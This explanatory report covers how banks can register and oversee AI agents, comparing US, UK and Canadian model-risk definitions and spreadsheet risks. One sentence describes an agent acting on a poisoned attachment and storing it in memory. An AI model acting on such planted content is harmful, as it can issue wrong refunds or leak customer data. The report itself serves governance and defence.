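# What to register and oversee when AI agents combine models, prompts and tools

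## The parts of an AI agent and what an inventory is for

An AI agent is a software system that works towards a goal over several steps, with a language model determining each step. By this definition, a program that reads a customer's complaint, looks up the account and issues a refund is an agent, but a chatbot that answers a question and stops is not. There is no settled definition, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework instead uses features that agents have in common, chiefly some independent planning and action over multiple steps.

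Organisations that run agents need an inventory, which is an up-to-date list of those agents with the facts people need to manage the risk of each item. The unit of oversight is whatever gets its own entry, owner, assessment and approval. An agent combines parts, often from several suppliers, and each part can change independently, so someone has to decide which part or combination an entry describes.

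### The parts

The central part of an AI agent is a language model, which consists mainly of its weights, the trained numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open models, describes a bare model as having no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops.

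Sampling settings control how the software picks each word. The model's weights give a score to every candidate next word (strictly a token, which may be part of a word), and the software picks one at random, with the chance of a word with score s proportional to exp(s/T), where T is the temperature. If there are only two candidate words, with scores of 2 and 1, the first is picked about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 88% at 0.5. Two other settings, top_p and top_k, exclude unlikely words. Newer models also have an effort setting, which influences how much work goes into a response.

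The system prompt is the standing text that the deployer gives the model before any user input to set its role, rules and tone. The scaffold is the software that runs the model in a loop, manages its memory and passes its requests to tools. Usage varies. In *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, "scaffold" and "harness" both mean everything except the weights, including the system prompt, while Hugging Face counts the prompt as part of the scaffold and calls the loop the "harness". For oversight, it is more useful to treat the prompt and the software separately, because different people often edit them.

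An agent's short-term memory is the text of the current run. Its long-term memory is kept in outside storage until the scaffold copies it back into the model's input, and retrieved documents, such as a policy manual, reach the model the same way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a good reason to treat memory as a separate part. If an agent reads a poisoned attachment, acts on it and stores it in memory, the fault lasts, which could not happen in a system without memory.

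Tools are functions that let an agent use other systems, for instance to query a database or make a payment. The model only writes the request to use a tool, and the scaffold carries it out. A tool permission is the agent's right to read from or act on a particular system, including any limits on that right. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, which depends on its tools and permissions, from its autonomy, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. An agent may also call sub-agents, each with its own model and scaffold, without needing to know how they work internally.

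### One dispute, step by step

A hypothetical bank uses an agent to handle disputed card payments. The agent reads a complaint, looks up transactions, issues refunds of up to $500 and writes to the customer.

1. A customer complains that a hotel charged her $180 after she cancelled. The scaffold joins her message to the system prompt, the bank's dispute rules and a list of tools, and sends the whole text to the model.
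2. The model returns a request to look up her transactions. The scaffold forwards it to the card system, which checks that the agent has read access and sends back her recent payments.
3. The scaffold adds the payments to the text and calls the model again. This time the model asks a fraud sub-agent, which another team built on another vendor's model, whether the charge fits a known scam. It does not.
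4. The model requests a refund of $180. The payment system compares the amount with the agent's $500 limit and posts the credit. A request for $620 would go to a member of staff.
5. The model drafts a letter. The scaffold emails it, saves a note of the case to memory and ends the run.

The dispute agent might handle the same complaint differently tomorrow, because the model chooses the next action at each step. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) treats this variation between runs as a basic fact for anyone governing agents. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows that an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). One clean run of the dispute agent is therefore weak evidence that it works reliably. The guide also distinguishes the transcript of a run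 from its outcome. The agent's letter may tell the customer that her money is on its way, but the outcome is whether the credit exists in the bank's ledger.

The $500 limit in step 4 could be a check inside the payment system, as above, or a sentence in the system prompt asking the model not to go higher. A one-line description of the agent would read the same in both cases. IMDA prefers the check because a tool-level control prevents the action, while a prompt only instructs the model not to take it.

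### Who can change each part, and how fast

The speeds below are rough, and a bank with strict release rules will be slower.

| Part | In the dispute agent | Who can change it | Usual speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A vendor's language model | The vendor; the bank's engineers can switch versions | Months for a new model, minutes for a switch |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, effort | Engineers, the vendor, or a firm relaying requests between them | Minutes |
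| System prompt | Tone, refund rules, when to involve staff | Engineers; on some platforms, business users | Minutes |
| Scaffold | The loop, logging, error handling | Engineers or the platform vendor | Hours to weeks |
| Memory and documents | Case notes, dispute manual | Business users who edit the manual; the agent as it runs; customers, through what they send | Seconds to minutes |
| Tools | Transaction lookup, refund, email | The team or supplier running each tool | Days, sometimes without notice |
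| Permissions | Read transactions, refund up to $500 | System administrators | Minutes |
| Sub-agents | The fraud check | The team that owns the sub-agent | Any of the above |

Prompts are easier to correct than weights. Fixing a mistake in what a model sees during training can require retraining it, but in a running agent, as Hugging Face puts it, "it's just text: change a prompt and redeploy."

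Vendors have been taking back control of sampling settings from engineers. In 2025 Anthropic told developers moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 to set temperature or top_p but not both; old code that set both would return an error. With Claude Opus 4.7, according to OpenRouter, a company that relays requests to AI models, temperature, top_p and top_k stopped having any effect. An ignored setting can go unnoticed for months because it doesn't return an error. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* also lists a new default of high effort for that model.

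The relay can also change how an agent behaves. On June 22, 2026, OpenRouter began passing on an effort setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models that it had previously ignored. If a bank reached its model through OpenRouter and had a forgotten effort value in its code, its agent could have started behaving differently that day, even though its staff had edited nothing and the model's weights were the same.

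How far control is split depends on the product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, with 45 fields of information on each. OpenAI controls both the model and the scaffold of its ChatGPT Agent. Businesses build their own agents on HubSpot's Breeze platform, which runs on OpenAI's models. The customer fills in prompt templates and sets which actions need approval. Staufer and colleagues call the result a joint product of platform and business user, in which neither side fully controls or can see what the other contributes. If the dispute agent came from such a platform, the employee who wrote its refund rules could not inspect the model applying them.

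### The jobs an inventory does

NIST, the US standards institute, describes an AI system inventory in the playbook to its risk management framework, which it is now revising. The inventory is an organised database of artifacts about a system or model, and may hold documentation, incident response plans, links to source code and the names of people to contact. NIST says it should let staff quickly answer questions such as when a given model was last refreshed or how many models the organisation has deployed. NIST prefers a complete inventory, but at a minimum it should cover high-risk systems. Banks have long kept such lists for their quantitative models, under a supervisory definition of "model" written before agents existed.

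An inventory of AI agents has to support six tasks: approval, assessment, monitoring, change control, incident tracing and retirement. These tasks do not all require the same entry.

The natural unit for approval is the use case, the business purpose that one or more agents serve, because a manager has to decide, for example, whether software should refund customers at all, and on what terms. PwC Singapore works this way with a report-drafting system that IMDA describes. A use case owner confirms the business need and stays accountable for responsible use, while a technical team looks after the prompts, models and tools.

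However, testers need a system they can run, and a purpose alone doesn't give them one. Anthropic writes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model working together. For the dispute agent, the prompt and the refund limit matter just as much. The sensible unit to assess is therefore the deployed agent, which is a specific combination of weights, prompt, scaffold and permissions, running for a stated purpose under a named owner.

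To monitor an agent, you need an identifier that appears in the logs. IMDA advises giving each agent a unique identity that others can verify cryptographically, tying it to a person, department or supervising agent, and issuing all identities from one central system. This suggests registering the login and its permissions.

Change control needs a more detailed inventory. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* lists a prompt tweak, a change to a tool's schema (the format of the requests it accepts) and a model upgrade as separate events that tests should guard against. IMDA suggests a lighter review for prompt refinements and possibly a full one for model updates. Organisations can't apply those tiers if the inventory records the agent as a single entry.

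Investigators trace incidents in two directions. After a wrong refund, they work back to the run, the versions in use that day and the person responsible. After discovering a flaw in a set of weights, they need to find every agent that uses those weights. This requires a component record, which is an entry for a part that several deployed agents may share. Retirement can likewise apply to an agent or to a component. When the bank closes the dispute agent, an administrator removes its login and its right to pay refunds, but leaves the weights alone because other agents depend on them. When the vendor withdraws the model, the bank loses the weights but still needs to settle disputes.

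Suppose the bank runs the agent in two countries, with the same weights and scaffold but different prompts and refund limits. The approver would be right to count one use case, the tester two agents, and the engineer planning for a model upgrade one set of weights.

### Five questions for any candidate unit

An inventory entry should change when the risk of harm changes and otherwise stay the same. If an administrator raises the refund limit from $500 to $5,000, the most the bank can lose on one wrong refund grows tenfold, but an entry for the model's weights would not change. Staufer and colleagues argue that safety-critical behaviour comes from planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the model's capabilities. Yet only four of the 30 agents they studied came with safety evaluations of the agent itself.

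Two people could count the same AI system differently. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical home assistant that spawns seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, consults another company's model and hands work to a cluster of small open models. The original and its copies might be one agent or eighteen. The unit counted could reasonably be the model, the instance (one running copy), the thread (one conversation) or the whole swarm.

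A written rule for what counts as one agent helps. Staufer and colleagues listed a company's ready-made agents and its agent builder together when both served comparable uses, and separately when their audiences differed. Their annotators had discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 fields, under 3%. This suggests that people can describe agents consistently, but it is weaker evidence that they can count them consistently, because the annotators filled in those fields after the team had settled what counted as one agent.

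*Does it have one accountable owner?* Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an AI's actions to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which separates agents from one another as actors with stable goals. They argue that the law will need both, since owners often cannot foresee or watch everything an agent does, and penalties may have to fall on the agent itself. Thin identity is mostly enough for a bank's inventory, provided the named employee has the power to change or stop the agent. A business user who controls only the prompt is therefore a poor choice of owner for the whole agent.

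*Does its identity survive routine change?* NIST's question about when somebody last refreshed a model makes sense only if the inventory entry stays the same through the refresh. If every prompt edit created a new unit, the dispute agent might need fresh approval several times a week, and its incident history would be spread over dozens of entries. But if the entry stays the same through new weights, a rewritten prompt and a limit ten times higher, last year's assessment describes an agent that no longer runs. This question is in tension with the first, because a unit defined finely enough to register every shift in risk will seldom stay the same for long.

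An auditor or supervisor should be able to check that the inventory entry matches what is running. Public information is often not enough to do this. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of 240 safety fields, and none on third-party testing for 23 of the 30 agents they studied. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically, so that a receiving site could confirm where they came from. A bank examiner can ask for more than is public, such as the prompt file or the payment system's table of limits. The model's weights are harder to check because they usually sit on the vendor's servers, where the bank sees only the version name it asked for and has to trust that the weights behind that name have not changed.

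## How bank supervisors have defined a model

*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers know by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, was the main US text on bank models and their inventories for fifteen years. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. A third supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted it in 2017. In April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with a shorter text that defines "model" more narrowly and excludes AI agents.

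### The 2011 definition

Under SR 11-7, a model is a "quantitative method, system, or approach" that applies theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". A typical example is a bank's fraud model, which uses the amount, merchant and country of a card payment to calculate the probability that the payment is fraudulent.

The words "method, system, or approach" are broad enough to cover anything from a single formula to a large computer system. The inputs can be opinions, as when loan officers grade a company's management from 1 to 5 and a formula turns the grades into a probability of default. This method is a model because its output is a number.

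The theories and assumptions can be statistical, economic, financial or mathematical. The fraud score, for instance, assumes that future fraud will resemble past fraud. Such assumptions can make a model wrong even when the software does what its programmers intended. The Federal Reserve and OCC attribute model risk to errors in the model and to the use of a sound model for the wrong job. A fraud score that works well on credit cards may fail on business payments even if its code has no faults.

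An estimate is a figure that people can later compare with what happened. If the score gives each of 1,000 payments a 2% chance of fraud, about 20 should be fraudulent. If 60 are, something is wrong with the model. Methods with purely qualitative outputs fell outside the definition, but a footnote asked banks to keep them under "a rigorous control process" too.

SR 11-7 also divides a model into three components. The input component delivers data and assumptions, the processing component turns them into estimates, and the reporting component turns the estimates into useful business information. For the fraud score, these are the feed of payment data, the formula, and the screen on which an analyst reads the result. Validators had to examine all three, so a model with a correct formula could still fail because of stale data or a misleading screen. Because the model included more than the formula,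 its equivalent in an AI agent would be closer to the deployed agent than to the weights.

### What an inventory entry contained and what it triggered

The agencies asked banks to list every model in use, in development or recently retired, and to put one party in charge of the firm-wide list. Each entry described the model's purpose, its actual or expected use, and any restrictions on it. The entry also listed the model's inputs and their sources, its outputs, and any other models inside the model. It recorded whether the model was working properly, when it was last updated, who had developed and validated it, the dates of past and planned validations, and how long the bank expected the model to remain valid.

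SR 11-7 also had a rule for counting models, under which a bank gave any variation that needed its own validation a separate entry, cross-referenced to the original. If the dispute agent ran in two countries with different prompts and refund limits, the bank would probably need two entries, because test results from one country might not hold in the other.

Once a model was in the inventory, its owner, usually in the business unit, was ultimately accountable for its use and performance. The owner had to make sure the model went through validation and approval, and promptly report new or changed models. Risk-control staff could restrict a model's use. Internal auditors checked whether the inventory was accurate and complete.

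Validation came before first use, and generally from people who had no stake in the result. It had three parts:

- *Conceptual soundness.* Validators examined the design, the data and the evidence behind the developers' choices.
- *Ongoing monitoring.* Staff checked that the model still worked as intended, that only approved people could change its code, and that a log recorded every change. They also tracked overrides, the cases in which users rejected the model's output. If overriding the model consistently improved results, it probably needed rebuilding.
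- *Outcomes analysis.* Staff compared estimates with actual results, as in the example of the 1,000 payments.

Banks had to review each model at least once a year and validate material changes before putting them into use.

The same principles applied to models from vendors. The Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to ask the vendor for evidence of how it had developed and tested the product, and for the product's known limitations. Banks then had to validate their own use of it. If the vendor kept its code secret, they could rely more on benchmarking against other models and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing an input slightly and observing the effect on the output. They also had to document any customisation and plan for the vendor withdrawing the product.

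Much of this would work for an agent. A bank that cannot inspect a language model's weights can still test a dispute agent by rewording a customer's complaint, without changing the facts, and checking whether the decision changes. The bank can document and justify the system prompt as a customisation. An annual review would work less well, because staff may edit the prompt several times a week.

### The April 2026 replacement

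The agencies issued the new guidance on April 17, 2026. It appears in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) and accompanies the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (Bulletin 2026-13, 2026).

A model must still produce quantitative estimates, but the method must now be "complex", a word the agencies added but did not define. They removed mathematical theories from the list, leaving statistical, economic and financial ones. They also dropped the description of the three components and the reference to techniques and assumptions. The definition now excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet sums, and deterministic rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

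The definition of model risk also became narrower. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) included damage to a bank's reputation, but model risk now means the potential for "adverse financial consequences". The change follows a wider policy. In June 2025 the Board dropped reputational risk from its examinations, according to a notice on the old guidance's cover letter. The narrower definition matters for agents that deal with customers, because when the dispute agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer loses money first, and the bank may lose nothing unless she complains or sues.

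The new guidance gives more space to materiality, which is how much depends on a model. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies define it by two factors, exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions, and a bank can often measure it, for example by the size of a portfolio. Purpose is a qualitative judgement about what the model is for, and models that help to meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk rank higher.

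Suppose two banks use the same fraud score for the same purpose, one on $2 billion of payments a year and the other on $20 million. The first bank's exposure is a hundred times larger, so it has reason to test the score more thoroughly. If a bank decides that a model is immaterial, it can simply identify the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. Materiality is separate from inherent risk, which comes from the model's complexity, assumptions and data, so even a simple model can be highly material.

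The agencies kept the 2011 advice to assess risk in aggregate as well as model by model. Several models may share data, assumptions or methods, so one fault can affect them all. Similarly, if ten agents at a bank run on one vendor's weights, a bad update can affect all ten on the same day, and ten separate assessments might not reveal this shared risk.

SR 26-2 has less force than its predecessor. The agencies state that it sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they add that supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and to smaller banks with unusually heavy exposure to models.

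The 2011 guidance said banks "should maintain" a model inventory, whereas SR 26-2 calls an inventory "common industry practice". An effective inventory still has enough information to understand model risks individually and in aggregate, but the agencies dropped the list of fields, the rule about variations and the annual review. Vendor models stay in scope, and banks should still validate and monitor them, but the agencies removed the instructions on what to demand from a vendor and how to plan for its withdrawal. Separate guidance may cover some of what was dropped. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) shows that a proposal on suppliers was still open for comment in November.

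### Footnote 3

In a footnote to the new definition, the agencies exclude generative AI and agentic AI models from the guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving." They add that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for any tool, process or system that the guidance does not cover. AI models that are neither generative nor agentic remain in scope, along with traditional statistical models.

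So a fraud score that a bank builds with machine learning is still a model. The dispute agent is outside the guidance, but the bank must still decide who approves it, who monitors it and how. The footnote doesn't define where agentic AI begins, so it is unclear whether the guidance covers a statistical model with a language model attached.

The OCC wrote in April 2026 that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future", covering model risk management and, in particular, banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have issued it by early December.

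### The British and Canadian definitions

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its expectations in *SS1/23* (2023), which took effect in May 2024. Its definition of a model closely follows the wording of SR 11-7 except at the end. *Model risk management*, a guide from the accounting and consulting firm Forvis Mazars, quotes the PRA's definition, in which a model processes input data into "output" that can be "quantitative or qualitative", whereas SR 11-7 required a quantitative estimate. Forvis Mazars calls the PRA's definition quite broad and notes that each firm has to produce its own.

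Despite this breadth, SS1/23 applies only to firms with permission to use internal models to calculate their regulatory capital, according to the PRA's *PS6/23* (2023). The PRA's approach to deterministic methods differs from the later American one. The consultancy Broadstone (2024) summarises the PRA's position as applying parts of the framework to significant deterministic methods. PwC's *PRA confirms model risk principles for banks* reports that the PRA kept its wording on these methods despite industry feedback.

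Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) went further in *Guideline E-23*, which defines a model as an application of assumptions or statistical techniques, "including AI/ML methods", that processes input data to "generate results". The previous version covered only models that produce quantitative estimates, as the law firm Deeth Williams Wall points out in *New guidance for AI models financial sector take effect May 2027*. The new version takes effect on May 1, 2027 for all federally regulated institutions, including insurers and trust companies.

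Firms objected that OSFI's definition of a model was too broad. In the letter accompanying *Guideline E-23*, the regulator replied that it had left the definition "intentionally broad", and it relied on risk ratings to keep the work manageable. A bank must identify all its models and keep a short record of each, with an ID, description, risk rating, owner, developer and origin. Only models with non-negligible risk go into the inventory, where the bank adds details such as the version, dependencies, approved uses, limitations and next review date. Some firms asked whether they could exclude low-risk uses of generative AI, such as summarising documents with ChatGPT. OSFI gave no blanket exemption and told them to rate the risk of each application in context.

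OSFI also declined institutions' request for a grace period in which they could validate a vendor's update after it had gone live, although a bank may adopt an exceptions policy for limited and specific uses. It made no allowance for vendors that refuse to share documentation. OSFI said that a review of a vendor's model should include any "fourth-party" models that feed it, meaning models that the vendor obtains from another supplier. For the dispute agent, that would mean reviewing both the fraud sub-agent and the other vendor's language model that it relies on.

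### The dispute agent under four definitions

The four definitions give different answers about whether the dispute agent, which pays refunds and writes to customers, is a model.

| Definition | Output it covers | Is the agent a model? | Where the definition breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2011 (SR 11-7) | Quantitative estimates | Probably not | The agent sends letters and refunds, not estimates |
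| US, 2026 (SR 26-2) | Quantitative estimates from complex methods | No, by express exclusion | One part can be in scope while the whole is out |
| UK (SS1/23) | Quantitative or qualitative output | Probably, at firms in scope | The edge of the model is unclear |
| Canada (E-23) | Any results | Yes | The minimum record has no field for permissions |

SR 11-7's requirement that a model produce quantitative estimates doesn't fit the agent's output. The language model calculates a score for every candidate for the next word, but the bank doesn't use those scores as estimates. The $180 refund isn't an estimate either, because the agent copied the amount from the transaction record. A cautious bank could still have argued that each refund implies an estimate that the customer's claim is probably valid.

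The reporting component also fits the dispute agent badly. The Federal Reserve and OCC described model risk as arising from decisions that people base on a model's outputs. The agent makes the decision itself, carries it out, and may not report to anyone until the credit is in the ledger. Automated loan approval had already removed people from some decisions when the agencies wrote this, but a fixed rule typically connected the score to the approval, and a validator could read that rule.

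Whether a bank classed an AI as a model used to matter less. State of AI, an online wiki, quotes the OCC's 2021 handbook on model risk, which told banks to match their controls to "the level of risk of the function that the AI supports", whether or not they classed the AI as a model. The April 2026 bulletin rescinded that handbook. Footnote 3 keeps the duty to choose controls but omits this test.

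SR 26-2 excludes the agent by name. It also excludes the $500 check inside the payment system, but for a different reason, which is that the check is a deterministic rule with no theory behind it. If the bank replaced the fraud sub-agent with an ordinary statistical fraud score, that score would be in scope, and validators would test whether its probabilities were accurate. The agent might still treat a 2% chance of fraud as grounds for refusing the customer. SR 26-2 warns that people can misuse a sound model, so a careful validator would ask what the agent does with the score, but the agent itself would still have no entry in the model inventory.

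The British definition covers letters and refunds because it accepts qualitative output. But "method, system, or approach" could mean the whole deployed agent or only the vendor's language model, which also turns input into output. If the bank registers only the language model, the entry will not reflect a change in the refund limit. SS1/23 doesn't apply to banks without permission to use internal capital models.

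E-23 fits best. Deeth Williams Wall's *Client advisory OSFI new E-23 model risk management guidelines* (2026) quotes the accompanying definition of AI, which includes decisions that can influence "physical or virtual environments". Issuing a refund is one such decision. OSFI includes a model's level of autonomy in its risk rating factors. Changes to algorithms, parameters or "supporting operational components" should prompt a review, and monitoring should detect version updates in external dependencies. A bank could reasonably treat a rewritten prompt or a new version of the vendor's weights as such a change.

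Even so, OSFI's minimum list of facts doesn't include the agent's authority to pay refunds or the limit on that authority. "Approved uses" comes closest, but a bank could write "settles card disputes" there without mentioning an amount. The dispute agent also saves notes on each case, which may change how it handles the next one even though its weights stay the same. OSFI tells institutions to set their own criteria for when a self-learning model has materially changed, so the bank has to decide whether an agent with a growing memory counts as self-learning.

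### Relief or a gap

One interpretation of the American change is that it frees banks from work that had become excessive. The law firm Davis Polk writes that bankers and others widely saw the 2011 guidance as overly prescriptive but unclear in key areas. The OCC (2026) presented the revision as part of its effort to "reduce unnecessary burden". It had already told community banks in 2025 that the old guidance did not require them to validate models every year. Sullivan & Cromwell, another law firm, describes a shift towards a more flexible approach based on principles.

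There is a good case for leaving simple tools out of the definition. When everything that meets a broad definition needs full validation, staff are encouraged to argue over whether something is a model, and validators have less time for the models that could do the most damage. Leaving agents out can be defended on similar grounds. A validation process for a credit model that changes once a year would be slow and costly for an agent whose prompt changes every week, and a bank might complete the process without learning much about the agent.

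The other reading is that the exclusion leaves a growing risk without guidance. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* observes that SR 11-7 made named people accountable for each model, and asks whether a bank could name the person responsible if an agent's decisions had a discriminatory effect. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts that the technology may be moving too fast for definitive guidance but argues that banks still have to face its risks.

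Examiners are already asking banks about AI, ahead of new guidance. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that regulators had begun to raise the subject in routine examinations. In September, the umbrella group for state supervisors, which together oversee about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for AI examinations, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported the same month that state attorneys general want Congress to reverse the federal agencies' direction.

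The most direct response came in November, when the OCC (2026) issued a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI, which it now calls "Super Intelligence" following an executive order. According to a footnote, the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems because Bulletin 2026-13 covers the rest. The OCC suggests classifying risk by the consequences of failure, the authority a bank gives the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. If the agent's rules are not based on statistical or economic theory, the definition of a model in SR 26-2 would exclude it even without footnote 3.

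Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what a bank may record before it deploys an agent: the agent's purpose, the data and systems it can reach, the actions it can take, and when a person must step in. The inventory may link these limits to an owner. Such a record would describe the dispute agent much better than anything in SR 11-7 does. But the framework creates no expectations for banks, and it comes from only one of the three agencies.

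The best argument for a narrow definition of a model is that it spares banks from treating arithmetic and fixed rules as models, and the best argument against it is that it can leave out agents that move money. A US bank can address both by keeping the narrow definition for its model inventory and writing a separate, broader one for agents. Canada's phrase "generate results" is a sensible starting point for the agent definition, if the bank adds actions to results. The bank can apply the same test of materiality with little change. If the dispute agent handles 3,000 complaints a month with a limit of $500 per refund, it can pay out at most $1.5 million a month, or $15 million if the limit is $5,000. The agent's purpose raises its ranking further, because consumer law governs how banks settle card disputes.

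## Borderline tools and spreadsheets outside the model definition

Bank staff often make decisions with end-user computing tools, which are spreadsheets, scripts or small databases that business staff have built for themselves. Some of these tools meet the supervisory definitions of a model. Many more don't, but a mistake in one can cost as much as a mistake in a model, and banks have been trying to control them for about twenty years. Prompts and small agents that employees write without the IT department's help pose a similar problem.

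### How banks tell a model from a calculator

Banks often called an important program a "tool" or "calculator" if it did not meet the model definition. The usual test is whether the program's output is an estimate. In SS1/23, the Prudential Regulation Authority treats models as a subset of "quantitative methods", which also include calculators and end-user computing tools. A model produces estimates, forecasts, predictions or projections. Staff should test whether any quantitative method that supports business decisions is implemented and used correctly. For a model, they should also check that it suits the decision and that its assumptions are valid.

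A spreadsheet that multiplies each loan's balance by its interest rate to work out the interest due next month is a calculator, and anyone with the same data can confirm the answer. If somebody adds a cell assuming that 8% of borrowers will repay early, the output becomes a forecast that nobody can confirm until the month is over. The spreadsheet is now a model, although the file still has the same name and owner.

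Examples of models in slides from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, include the Black-Scholes formula for pricing options and a method that predicts mortgage defaults from customers' calls to a call centre. The slides class bookkeeping and transaction recording as calculators.

A calculator can also matter because other systems or files use its output. RiskSpan, a consultancy that reviews spreadsheets for financial firms, recommends asking owners which other systems and files a spreadsheet populates, because a general question about its use may get a less helpful answer. RiskSpan suggests banks can usually leave spreadsheets off the list if they have no calculations or no links to other files. A spreadsheet with many tabs and hundreds of unique calculations probably belongs on the list whatever its use.

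Another test is how much depends on the result. Chambers and Hamill (2008), in *Controlling End User Computing Applications*, describe a project at a mid-sized international bank that listed only business-critical tools. A tool qualified if it met any one of these conditions:

- staff used it for financial or regulatory reporting
- it could change the financial statements by a material amount
- it supported decisions on significant investments or spending
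- it ran a core business function
- it supported decisions about revenue
- staff sent it outside the bank

The project team rejected a published scheme that rated spreadsheets by complexity and type of use, because the bank handled transactions of over €1 billion and even a simple spreadsheet could cause a large loss.

Later evidence supports their choice. Thorne and Collins (2026), in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, classified 121 publicly reported spreadsheet failures from 1995 to 2026. They found that the worst cases usually stood out for how critical the spreadsheet was rather than for the size of the error. For example, Norway's sovereign wealth fund lost about $92 million because someone entered one wrong date.

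The table applies the three tests to files that the card disputes department of the hypothetical bank might keep.

| File | Does it estimate anything? | Does it feed a model? | How material is it? | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total refunds paid this month, for the accounts | No | No | High | Tool, with documented checks |
| Next year's refunds, assuming 6% growth | Yes | Perhaps the budget model | Medium | Model |
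| Merchants sorted into risk groups | No | Yes, the fraud score | As high as the score | Tool, linked to the score's entry |
| Staff holiday rota | No | No | Low | No entry |

All these tests can miss a dangerous file if staff look only for wrong numbers. In 2022, a British Ministry of Defence spreadsheet exposed details of roughly 18,700 Afghan applicants through rows hidden from the sender. The harm did not depend on any calculation, so a filter that excluded files without calculations could have excluded this one. Thorne and Collins recorded eight cases of hidden or embedded data from 2020 to 2026, compared with four in the previous 25 years.

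### One bank's growing list

UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, published an account of an unnamed bank whose inventory grew from 300 models to nearly 3,000 models and tools in five years. Its author, Jeremy Condie, worked for ClusterSeven, which sells software for managing spreadsheets. Only the second count includes tools, so the bank did not necessarily have ten times as many models. Condie attributes almost all growth of this kind to spreadsheets that staff had newly identified as models, or to tools that turned out to supply a model with important data, so many of the additions may already have been in use when the bank counted 300.

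Other figures for the number of tools also come from firms with something to sell. RiskSpan reports that scans routinely find tens of thousands of potential files, even at institutions that aren't especially large. These scans start from file extensions such as .xls and .xlsx, so the total includes rotas and contact lists as well as tools. *Governing the Invisible*, an article from the software vendor Mitratech, also gives a figure of tens of thousands for major banks, citing surveys it does not name. Together, these accounts suggest that a bank might have hundreds of recognised models, thousands of items worth recording and tens of thousands of files to search. But they describe different institutions, and none gives a method that an outsider could repeat.

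Academic research provides better evidence on how often spreadsheets contain errors than on how many spreadsheets a bank has. Thorne and Collins cite experiments and audits in which roughly 1% to 5% of formula cells contained an error. If each formula independently has a 1% chance of containing an error, a spreadsheet with 100 formulas has a 63% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). At 5% per formula, the chance is over 99%.

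The cost of spreadsheet errors is hard to estimate because firms have little reason to publicise them. *The Importance and Criticality of Spreadsheets in the City of London* (2007) drew on 23 interviews in London's financial district. Without being asked, two interviewees described recent spreadsheet errors that led to losses or other trouble involving "many tens of millions of pounds".

Chartis Research's *Quantification of End User Computing Risk in Financial Services* put the value at risk from such tools at $12.1 billion for the 50 largest financial institutions, meaning that losses should exceed that amount in only one year out of 40. The estimate relies on publicly disclosed losses and leaves out fines and lost customers. *Defining and Adopting an End User Computing Policy* (2019) dates the report to June 2016 and cites a copy on ClusterSeven's website, so the report circulated partly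 as sales material.

### The London Whale

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives. The press called the trader behind the largest positions the "London Whale". Early that year, the office had adopted a new value-at-risk model that made its portfolio look less risky than the old model had.

JPMorgan Chase's management task force published its findings in January 2013, along with a board committee's review (*Form 8-K*, 2013). According to passages quoted in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*, the model ran through a series of Excel spreadsheets, and someone had to copy and paste data from one to the next by hand.

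To measure how far a rate had moved, the modeller meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but one formula in the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct answer is 10 divided by 105, or about 9.5%, but the formula gives 10 divided by 210, or about 4.8%. Because the sum is always twice the average, the formula halved every movement. This made the portfolio look less volatile and lowered the value at risk, although the task force could not establish by exactly how much.

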